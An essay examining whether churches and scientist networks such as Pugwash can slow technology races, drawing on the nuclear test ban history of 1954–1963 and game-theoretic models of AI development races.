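# Can Religious Bodies and Scientist Networks Slow Races in Dangerous Technology?

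## Who the moral authorities are and how they could slow a race

Since 1945, churches and networks of scientists have tried to restrain the building, testing and use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 both are trying to do the same with artificial intelligence, which companies and states are competing to develop. A papal encyclical (a formal teaching letter) from that year is about the technology. It is an open question how far people without armies or cabinet seats can slow such a race, and most of the evidence comes from the efforts to restrain nuclear weapons.

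A non-state moral authority is a person or body that others heed for its standing or knowledge but that cannot command states or companies. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or cuts safety, because it expects its rivals to do so. Two countries that arm heavily for unrelated reasons are not racing in this sense. An actor's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor. For example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. If Washington and Moscow would have signed it in the same year and on the same terms had scientists and bishops stayed silent, then the scientists and bishops had no counterfactual influence on it, even if the signatories thanked them.

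Much of the disagreement about the record comes from failing to distinguish between being heard, changing a decision and slowing a race. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) report in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that in the 1960s heads of state sent messages of support to the annual meetings of Pugwash, an East-West network of scientists, so Pugwash was being heard. Knopf (2018) concluded in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that in the early 1980s public protest led the Reagan administration to begin arms talks earlier than it had intended, so protest changed a decision. Neither finding establishes whether the two superpowers then built weapons more slowly.

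### The churches and the scientists

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope, is a borderline case of a non-state authority. It exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's governments and can join treaties, but it has no army to reduce or weapons to trade away. National bishops' conferences, the standing assemblies of a country's Catholic bishops, lack that diplomatic rank but have closer ties to local voters, officers and legislators. Protestants have no pope and act together through councils such as the World Council of Churches, founded in 1948, whose statements have influence only to the extent that member churches adopt them.

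Scientists draw their authority from knowledge. They can tell a government what a bomb does to a city or whether a distant instrument would detect a test, and some of them built the weapons. After Hiroshima they formed national groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, and asked politicians for international control of nuclear weapons to prevent an arms race, but the arms race still happened.

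A second wave of organising began with an accident in March 1954, when Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, exploded with much more force than its planners expected. Radioactive fallout showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race and called on scientists of all countries to meet. Nine of them were Nobel laureates and one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc (Kraft and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, 2020).

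In July 1957, after two years of arrangements, twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate who paid for the event. They came as individuals, not as government representatives. The meeting was an early form of what diplomats now call Track II, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival countries. The scientists aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open among themselves and educate the public. A Continuing Committee of five, chaired by Russell and with members from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, chose the topics and guests for later conferences, which were by invitation only. The senior British and American members looked for guests from the political left and right, and where possible for people with ties to government. By 1967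 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

Pugwash's funding put its reputation for neutrality at risk. Eaton funded the first, second and fifth conferences, but his anti-war campaigning struck much of the American public as pro-Soviet, and the committee broke with him as the movement entered its third year because it feared for that reputation. A private Austrian foundation bore most of the cost of the third and fourth conferences. During the 1960s the national science academy of each host country paid. This money was steadier and carried some prestige, but it came from official bodies. Kraft and colleagues point out that in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany the national scientific institutions also acted as go-betweens for scientists and the state.

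### Five channels of influence

Bodies of this kind have at least five ways of acting on a race.

- They can speak to leaders in private. Kennedy urged Norman Cousins, a founder of the American disarmament group SANE, to use a meeting with Nikita Khrushchev to smooth the path to a test ban, as Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, recounts.
- They can supply facts and means of verification, that is, of checking that the other side keeps an agreement. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962 American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely, according to Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash.
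- They can move the public. In the 1980s American campaigners proposed a US-Soviet freeze on the testing, development and deployment of nuclear weapons, and polls found 70 to 80 percent of Americans in favour.
- They can change what counts as acceptable. Eisenhower complained that nuclear testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was.
- They can refuse to do the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, later the long-serving secretary general of Pugwash, left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, once the danger of a German bomb had receded.

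Some of these methods conflict. A scientist who wants a minister to listen has good reason to avoid denouncing the minister in public, while a mass movement needs to make a plain demand loudly. The leaders of Pugwash were wary even of the word "peace", which Western audiences associated with Soviet propaganda, and Kraft and Sachse describe the leaders' ideal as passing findings discreetly to governments through political contacts. Refusing to work on a project slows it only if the person is hard to replace or if others follow. By Street's account, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Verification affects a race more directly than the other methods because it changes what each side can safely assume about the other.

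Public pressure also works better at some moments than at others. Knopf studied American protests against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, against missile defences in the late 1960s, and for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, and supplemented the case studies with a statistical test. Protest could force arms control onto the agenda or make one proposal the priority, as the fallout protests did for a test ban under Eisenhower. It could help again when the Senate voted on a treaty. But protesters had little effect on the details of a treaty while diplomats were negotiating them, and the freeze itself never became policy.

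### Three readings of the nuclear record

Lawrence Wittner, the historian of the world disarmament movement, argues that the movement was decisive. In his view, governments left to themselves gravitate towards nuclear weapons, and a history of nuclear restraint that omitted the movement would be like a history of civil rights laws that omitted the civil rights movement. His best evidence is the testimony of officials. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, attributed the 1963 test ban treaty primarily to "world opinion". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave the major credit to two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. These statements deserve weight because a national security adviser has no obvious interest in admitting that outsiders forced the government to act. But a politician may like to credit the public with a treaty he wanted for other reasons.

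Wittner also uses timing as evidence. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he identified three surges of protest since 1945 and matched each to stronger government action on arms control. After the Cold War, the pressure weakened, India and Pakistan became nuclear powers, and the US Senate rejected a comprehensive test ban. This pattern suggests that protest influenced governments but doesn't prove it, because a growing danger of war could prompt both protest and negotiations.

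Two commentators at that talk accepted the broad thesis but disputed its strength. David Patterson, a historian and former editor of the State Department's documentary series, thought most leaders were fairly pragmatic and the movement was only one of several important factors. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, discussed the "zero option", Reagan's proposal to remove all intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe. Wittner treats it as a concession to protest. Riveles called it a ploy by an administration that expected Moscow to refuse and wanted to win public support for deploying American missiles. In both accounts, the protests explain why the administration made the offer, and once Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it, the administration could not easily back out. "We had to take yes for an answer," said Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director.

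Realists, who explain what states do by their power and security, think that state interests decided the outcome and that the movements had little influence on it. A writer in New Politics reports that some have proposed, half in jest, giving the Nobel Peace Prize to the atomic bomb. Cameron (2020) makes a more careful case in *What History Can Teach*, arguing that the superpowers used the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the strategic arms agreements of 1972 to contain threats to their joint dominance, including a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to newly independent states. If so, a peace movement can welcome a treaty that it did little to bring about.

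A signed agreement does not prove that the parties meant to cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three purposes that states and campaigners pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability, and advantage over a rival, for instance by limiting the weapons in which the rival is stronger. The movements may still have mattered, because Maurer finds that the successful agreements served several purposes at once, so a government seeking advantage and a public seeking disarmament could back the same text. There may then be no good answer to which of them produced it, but one can still ask whether the text would have passed if either had been missing.

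Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make the realist case against crediting new ideas with ending the superpower rivalry. They grant that material circumstances never dictate a single policy. But they find that economic decline constrained Soviet leaders in the 1980s much more than earlier studies had assumed, and that the apparent effects of new ideas largely reflected this pressure. They test this by looking at Soviet hardliners, who felt the economic pressure but resisted Western ideas or never encountered them. The more these hardliners came to accept retreat, the less new ideas are needed to explain it.

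Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues that the influence was real but depended on access and timing. In *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995), he credits a transnational community of disarmament advocates with considerable success in shaping Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. As the Soviet system opened after 1989, such advocates became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out. He explained why in a conversation recorded in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Spencer, 1994). While the Communist Party held its monopoly, few outsiders could reach the top leaders, but an idea that those leaders adopted became policy. Once Gorbachev had lost control and faced pressures from other sides, persuading him achieved less.

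This is in tension with Wittner, who credits Nevada-Semipalatinsk, a mass movement that emerged late in the Soviet period, with forcing the closure of Soviet test sites. If he is right, opening the system helped protesters even as it weakened advisers. The two findings can both be true, because dispersing power makes private access less valuable and public pressure more valuable.

In a review of Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) stresses that the people and organisations involved won a hearing because they were credible. Timing also matters and is harder to control. Patricia Lewis, a British advocate of the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, told Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, that one of her papers had helped governments start discussing the bomb as a humanitarian issue, but that she doubted it would have had the same effect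 ten years earlier.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Governments still keep many of the relevant nuclear files classified, and the conversations that mattered most to Pugwash were deliberately informal. Evangelista, who had worked in the Soviet archives, told Spencer in 1994 that they held less than one might hope. A historian can often show that a scientist met an official and that the official's government later changed its position, but not what happened in between.

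Participants in Pugwash have written their own accounts of it. Rotblat wrote early histories of the movement, and Kraft and Sachse observe that insider accounts and biographies established the basic story of scientists who bridged the Cold War divide. Street, an officer of the movement, wrote in 2025 that Pugwash is widely said to have laid the foundations for the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 ABM Treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Pugwash may deserve some of that credit, but a list of treaties does not show how much belongs to Pugwash and how much to the negotiators and everyone else who worked on them.

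Campaigners also define success differently. In more than forty interviews, Onderco found that those close to the 2017 prohibition treaty cited its existence as proof of their impact, although it has led to no disarmament. A Cameroonian activist counted having a seat in his country's security discussions as success. Many American and West European campaigners judged themselves by agreements between nuclear powers and thought that civil society was failing. Onderco leans towards answering "not really" to the narrower question of whether civil society directly reduces the risk of nuclear use.

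Researchers also introduce bias when they start with a treaty and work backwards to the people who wanted it. Several of the best-known studies of Pugwash concern the test ban or the ABM Treaty, both of which came about. A fair estimate of how often such efforts work would also count the failures. Enormous protests did not stop Reagan from deploying American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union ended an eighteen-month halt to testing in February 1987 because the United States would not join it.

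Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on state policy and influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, which leave different kinds of evidence. They judge that Pugwash arguably changed the climate and may also have influenced policy directly. Direct influence ought to leave traceable evidence, such as a phrase from a conference paper that turns up in a negotiating brief. A change of climate shows in the options that officials drop or never raise. When some of Eisenhower's officials asked for more flexibility to use nuclear weapons, he cited "the current state of world opinion" against them, a remark that can't be traced to any single petition or sermon. The government also helped shape this climate. Riveles recalled that he and his colleagues responded to the disarmament movement every day, and that each side was trying to win over the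 same public.

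## What theories of races predict about moral pressure

Eisenhower treated hostile world opinion as a disadvantage of testing or using nuclear weapons. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large such a disadvantage must be, and who must face it, before rivals stop racing.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs; the other faces the same table.

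| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a stigma of 2 on racing alone | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows show a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

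Now suppose that churches and scientists make it shameful to race against a rival who is holding back, and that the resulting loss of votes and allies lowers a government's payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. Each state then does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, and to race if it expects a race. Mutual restraint has become stable, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

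The outcome depends on what each side expects. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good once p reaches one half. For a stigma of size s, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/s, so a stigma of 4 would lower the required confidence to one quarter, and a stigma below 1 would have no effect. But no stigma of this kind, however large, removes the need for confidence that the rival will hold back, because a state that expects its rival to race can race too without incurring the stigma.

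If only one side feels the stigma, the other still has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the first side does. The first side expects this and races too, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A heavier stigma would not change its choice, since the stigma applies only to racing alone and the other side always races. A peace movement with influence in only one country should therefore fail to stop the race, even if it persuades everyone there.

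Stigma is likely to affect some competitors more than others. *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (Price 2003), a review of research on cross-border campaigns, describes shaming as a way to change what a target expects to lose by its actions. It reports that campaigns tend to need leaders who care about their country's reputation. Advocacy may therefore work best where it is least needed, a possibility Price takes from the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink.

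The wording of the moral demand matters too. Suppose racing lowers a government's payoff by 2 even when it is responding to a rival. Racing then yields 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while restraint yields 3 or 0. A government that accepts the demand therefore holds back whatever it expects its rival to do. If both accept it, neither needs to trust the other. If only one does, that government gets 0 and its rival gets 4, which is the outcome that opponents of one-sided disarmament fear.

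Verification raises p by giving each side grounds to expect restraint. It can also limit the damage from misplaced trust. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the victim to recover and get 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls from one half to one third. In a contest with many rounds, verification can support restraint even without stigma, because each side can threaten to race in future if the other cheats now, and that threat works only if cheating can be detected. With the original payoffs, the threat suffices if each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

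The numbers are illustrative, and the game is highly simplified. It treats each state as a single decision-maker that knows both sides' payoffs, and it assumes the stigma exists without explaining how a sermon or a petition would put pressure on a minister.

### Disagreement about the payoffs

Much of the argument about pausing AI depends on which of these games the parties are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. The game may also differ within a single technology. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. If that is right, spreading a common safety practice should be easier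 than slowing a race for capability.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, how far one is ahead and how much the winner gains. When the states expect little enough harm from a catastrophe, both race, and the temptation is greatest when they are nearly level. When they expect very great harm, both pause. Between these extremes, they may face a trust game like the one above, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A moral appeal that persuades only the leader to pause may therefore give the laggard that chance.

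Scientists can change the payoffs without shaming anyone. If they convince both governments that any race, by one side or both, exposes everyone to an expected loss of 2, the original payoffs fall to 2 for racing alone, −1 for racing together, and −2 for holding back while the rival races. The threshold is again one half. A shared fear therefore has the same effect as a stigma. It also has the same weakness, because a government that expects its rival to race is already in danger and still gains 1 by racing too.

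Religious bodies and scientists may be able to help slow a race only if governments already fear disaster. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn only 1. Without a risk of disaster, both players do better if both race. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the risk exceeds about 13 percent. Governments that put the risk lower would see no shared problem for a church or a scientist to help them solve.

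### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up when each wants to be first. The three researchers focused on AI but thought the model applied to other technologies in which the first to succeed gains a large advantage. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

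When teams know nobody's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. A larger n lowers s because a team in a crowded field has little chance of winning anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

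The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where μ is 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowing skill levels usually makes a race more dangerous because it shows teams when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When all skill levels are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a closer race is less safe. But if teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. Public knowledge can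 be safer than private knowledge when e and μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, are both low.

Enmity (e) is the quantity in the model that a moral authority has the best chance of changing. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes μ, and that the way to reduce the number of teams, n, is to encourage them to merge. They suggest that enmity can fall if nations and groups build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which is close to what Pugwash was trying to do. In the five-team case with no knowledge, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. But moral language can also raise enmity. A preacher who persuades the public that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe has raised e to 1.

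In this model somebody always builds the technology, so it cannot represent a moratorium or scientists who refuse to work. Every team also feels the same enmity and chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to what the others do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels, both are stable. Outside persuasion has the most scope there, because it need only change what each firm expects the other to do.

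Secrecy makes restraint harder in this setting. A firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the pace. The two models do not really conflict. In the earlier one, teams learn who is strong and then make a single choice, to which their rivals cannot respond. Here, firms see what their rival is doing in time to react, which is the kind of information inspectors in an arms agreement would need to supply. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

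In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society, and a religious body might hope to persuade the people who run them to do so. But the model has only two firms, doesn't let them choose the pace of safety research, and assumes that both know how dangerous their position is.

### Experts and the structure of the state

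Governments in the nuclear age could not know the dangers so exactly, since nobody had fought a war in which both sides had the bomb. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that experts' theories took the place of this knowledge. He calls the experts an epistemic community, meaning a network with a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy they want adopted.

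Jerome Wiesner, whom Adler quotes, shows how a belief about causes can lead to a policy. Before he advised Kennedy, Wiesner directed the staff of the Gaither Study, an official American review of defence. He concluded that protecting the population in a global nuclear war was not feasible, and that more spending would not prevent an enormous loss of life as long as Moscow tried to match the American effort. Someone who believes this would no longer assign a payoff of 4 to racing alone.

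In Adler's account, an American community developed the theory of arms control, Washington chose its ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty of 1972. The community did not need to be united, since its factions had enough in common to oppose their rivals. A church is not this kind of community, because its authority does not rest on tested knowledge of how wars begin, but it can carry the experts' conclusions to people who would never read them. Mass movements could help in a similar way. Adler notes that SANE sometimes came to the arms controllers' aid despite having a radically different vision of peace.

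The weak point in Adler's theory is that a government may choose experts who recommend what it already wants, in which case they don't change its policy. Price thinks Matthew Evangelista answers this objection with cases in which scientists told leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still had a profound effect on security policy. Even so, Adler's theory explains more about where ideas come from than about when a government will act on them.

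Evangelista's own theory is about that second step. He concluded from the Soviet case that a centralised state is hard for outsiders to influence but acts quickly once its leaders are persuaded. A fragmented state offers many ways in, but advocates must then build a coalition of legislators and officials and hold it together. Scholars in the 1970s had expected outsiders to have influence mainly in democracies and on matters other than security, as he recalls in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), which implied that Soviet security policy would be almost impossible to influence. *Nonprofit environmental organizations in world politics* applies Evangelista's reasoning to green groups, but adds that they are still more likely to succeed overall in open states.

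Whether that qualification holds depends on both the chance of getting a hearing and the chance of succeeding once heard. If advocates have one chance in ten of reaching the leaders of a closed state and eight in ten of persuading those they reach, they succeed 8 percent of the time. If they have eight chances in ten of a hearing in an open state and then one in ten of winning a lasting policy, they succeed at the same rate. Evangelista's theory predicts whether advocates will have more trouble getting a hearing or winning a lasting policy, and so whether they should look for a private adviser or a public majority, but it doesn't predict which kind of state they will influence more often.

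It also considers one state at a time, whereas slowing a race requires restraint from at least two. Price draws a related warning from Evangelista's history, in which hardliners on each side of the Cold War often strengthened the case of hardliners on the other, and reformers who made concessions without getting any in return risked being discredited and even losing power. A scientist who persuades one leader to hold back may therefore have only a short time to find a willing partner on the other side.

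## How far scientists and churches brought about the 1963 test ban

Between 1957 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each showed interest several times in ending nuclear tests, but seldom at the same time. On 25 July 1963, they and Britain initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes it as the Cold War rivals' first major formal arms control agreement. Scientists and churches might have influenced whether there was a treaty, when it was agreed, or which tests it covered, and the evidence differs for each.

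### Fallout becomes a public issue

Castle Bravo, the American test of March 1954, had the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American tests, knew more about the fallout than it published. That November its director of biology and medicine told an internal committee that radioactive iodine from the spring's Pacific tests had reached thyroids all over the United States. He also reported that strontium-90 was increasing in New York's milk. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) quotes his report. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of about 28 years. The body absorbs it as if it were calcium, so it lodges in bones and teeth.

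Official secrecy meant that outside scientists could tell the public things the government had not. According to *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023), Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released, and the press coverage increased public anger. In April 1957 Radio Oslo broadcast an appeal against testing by Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and physician who ran a mission hospital in Gabon and had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Three more appeals followed a year later. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, answered Schweitzer in an open letter, which shows that officials had heard him but not that he changed their policy.

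The chemist Linus Pauling started a petition in 1957 to end all nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and within months about 11,000 scientists from around the world had signed. Gronlund counts Albert Einstein among the early signatories, but Einstein died in April 1955. He had signed a different appeal that year, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

Scientists disagreed about how much the danger should matter. Pauling predicted that the tests already conducted would cause a million early deaths. In 1957 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists found little dispute about the basic measurements of exposure, but thought governments should give fallout only "moderate weight" and decide about testing mainly on other grounds. In 1963 the US Federal Radiation Council estimated that, over thirty years, all past tests would give the average person about one-thirtieth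 of the dose from natural radiation. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a small added risk to everyone alive can kill many people. The size of the toll is still uncertain. Alvarez and Mangano cite a government estimate of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans from worldwide fallout, and an economist's estimate of at least 395,000 excess American deaths from the Nevada tests alone.

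The protests most clearly influenced the 1958 decision to stop nuclear testing. Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) quotes Eisenhower telling leading weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the political losses from further testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". These conversations are better evidence than a politician's later tribute to public opinion because neither man was trying to please the public. That autumn the American, Soviet and British governments stopped testing. The United States gave up less than it might have, however, because it had just completed a series of 37 tests.

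### What the scientists could agree on

The United States had insisted since 1946 that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to check it, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and discuss controls later. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), both came to see a test ban as a manageable first step, but they still disagreed about whether to agree on the ban or the controls first. Eisenhower wanted scientists to design a monitoring system before diplomats met. Khrushchev at first called this a delaying tactic, then accepted it in May 1958.

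Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August for the Conference of Experts. The American team reflected the divisions at home. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. After thirty sessions, the delegates agreed that a system for detecting violations was technically feasible, and diplomats opened negotiations on 31 October. The scientists had removed an obstacle to negotiation, but they did so as delegates chosen by governments.

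Their agreement rested on little evidence. To judge how well instruments could detect underground tests, the experts had recordings of only one explosion, of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). American seismologists concluded from new data, supplied by the American tests that ended in October 1958, that small underground tests would be harder to identify than the conference had thought. The Soviet government resisted reopening the question for months, but in November 1959 it sent scientists to a second technical meeting.

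The problem was to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, since both shake the ground. Seismologists measure the size of a shock as a magnitude, M, so the delegations needed a formula linking M to the yield of an explosion, Y, in kilotons. The Americans fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out some readings as unreliable, recalculated others and arrived at M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but at one kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the lower magnitude meant that inspectors would have to distinguish a test from many more earthquakes. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists' final estimate was 3,000.

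A theory from the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, made the problem worse. The physicist Edward Teller, the driving force behind the American hydrogen bomb and an opponent of a test ban, had suggested the work. RAND scientists calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, a test with 20 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb could escape detection. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might strengthen the signal.

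Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe, an outspoken American supporter of arms control, defended the cavity theory alongside one of its inventors, who opposed a ban. The American delegates had no instructions to stress disagreement, and the official records contain no evidence that the Soviet delegates doubted their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them differently. Despite their political differences, the Americans at Geneva seem to have shared the standards of proof that Adler expects of an epistemic community, but the Soviet scientists did not share them.

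### From the moratorium to Moscow

The halt in testing ended before the diplomats had reached agreement. In August 1959, Humphrey warned fellow senators in *Shall the United States Resume Nuclear Tests?* (1959) that if the talks failed, any new talks would "tinkle in a hollow chamber". The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which wrecked a summit between the leaders, and it resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) summarises a newspaper report that the 1962 tests alone produced as much fallout as all earlier testing since 1945.

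American public opinion didn't hold Kennedy back from resuming nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, July 1963) reported that 82 percent approved of his decision. The most common reason, given by 45 percent, was to stay ahead of Russia. Only 4 percent opposed the tests because they thought the tests endangered health. Most Americans also wanted a test ban, but not one that bound only the United States.

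In 1962, scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic stations, which would have let the Soviet Union accept monitoring with fewer foreigners on its soil. That December, Khrushchev took up the idea and also offered to allow two or three inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that a number in this range would be enough, but Dean denied this. Washington wanted eight to ten inspections and later came down to seven. Khrushchev, who said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, felt misled.

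The remaining gap was partly political. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), hearings in March 1963 showed that detection had advanced considerably since 1961. Yet the administration could not simply accept Khrushchev's figure of three inspections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured a U.S. Senate committee that any agreement would be submitted to the Senate as a treaty, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A treaty with three inspections might not have passed.

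Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE leader, became a go-between for Kennedy, Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. Kennedy had encouraged him to see Khrushchev. Cousins went to Moscow in December 1962 by way of the Vatican and asked Khrushchev to free Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian Catholic archbishop who had spent almost eighteen years in Soviet captivity. Khrushchev released Slipyj early in 1963, which showed he was willing to make a concession through this channel. Cousins returned in April and heard Khrushchev's complaint about the inspections. According to Wittner, Cousins overcame Khrushchev's suspicions of Kennedy, then persuaded Kennedy to give a speech offering "a breathtaking new approach" to the Soviet Union and wrote part of it.

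Kennedy gave that speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, and Wittner calls it an immediate success with Khrushchev. It may well have improved the atmosphere of the talks, but it cannot have caused them, because in it Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had already agreed to hold them. Macmillan had been pressing Kennedy since March to make a new approach, and the two had written jointly to Khrushchev in April. Cousins may have helped Khrushchev to agree, but the leaders were already in official contact, so it is hard to say what would have happened without him.

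John XXIII published his encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth") on 11 April and addressed it to all people of good will as well as to Catholics. He asked for an end to the arms race, a ban on nuclear weapons, and simultaneous arms reductions under effective control, and warned that continued testing could endanger life on earth. He asked both sides to act together, so a government could agree without fearing that it would be the only one to comply. The encyclical did not prompt Macmillan's approach to Kennedy, which came earlier. There is a stronger case that the pope had influence through his contacts with Khrushchev, which, like those of Cousins, made it easier for a communist leader and a Catholic president to trust each other a little.

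Other Christians disagreed about whether to deal with Moscow at all. In *Test Ban*, Christianity Today's collection of comments by church leaders, the secretary of a Ukrainian evangelical group conceded that peoples under communist rule welcomed the treaty as reducing the risk of nuclear war, but objected that negotiating with their rulers strengthened the rulers' hold over them. Another contributor predicted a disastrous plunge into a communist trap. The churches therefore put no united pressure on American senators.

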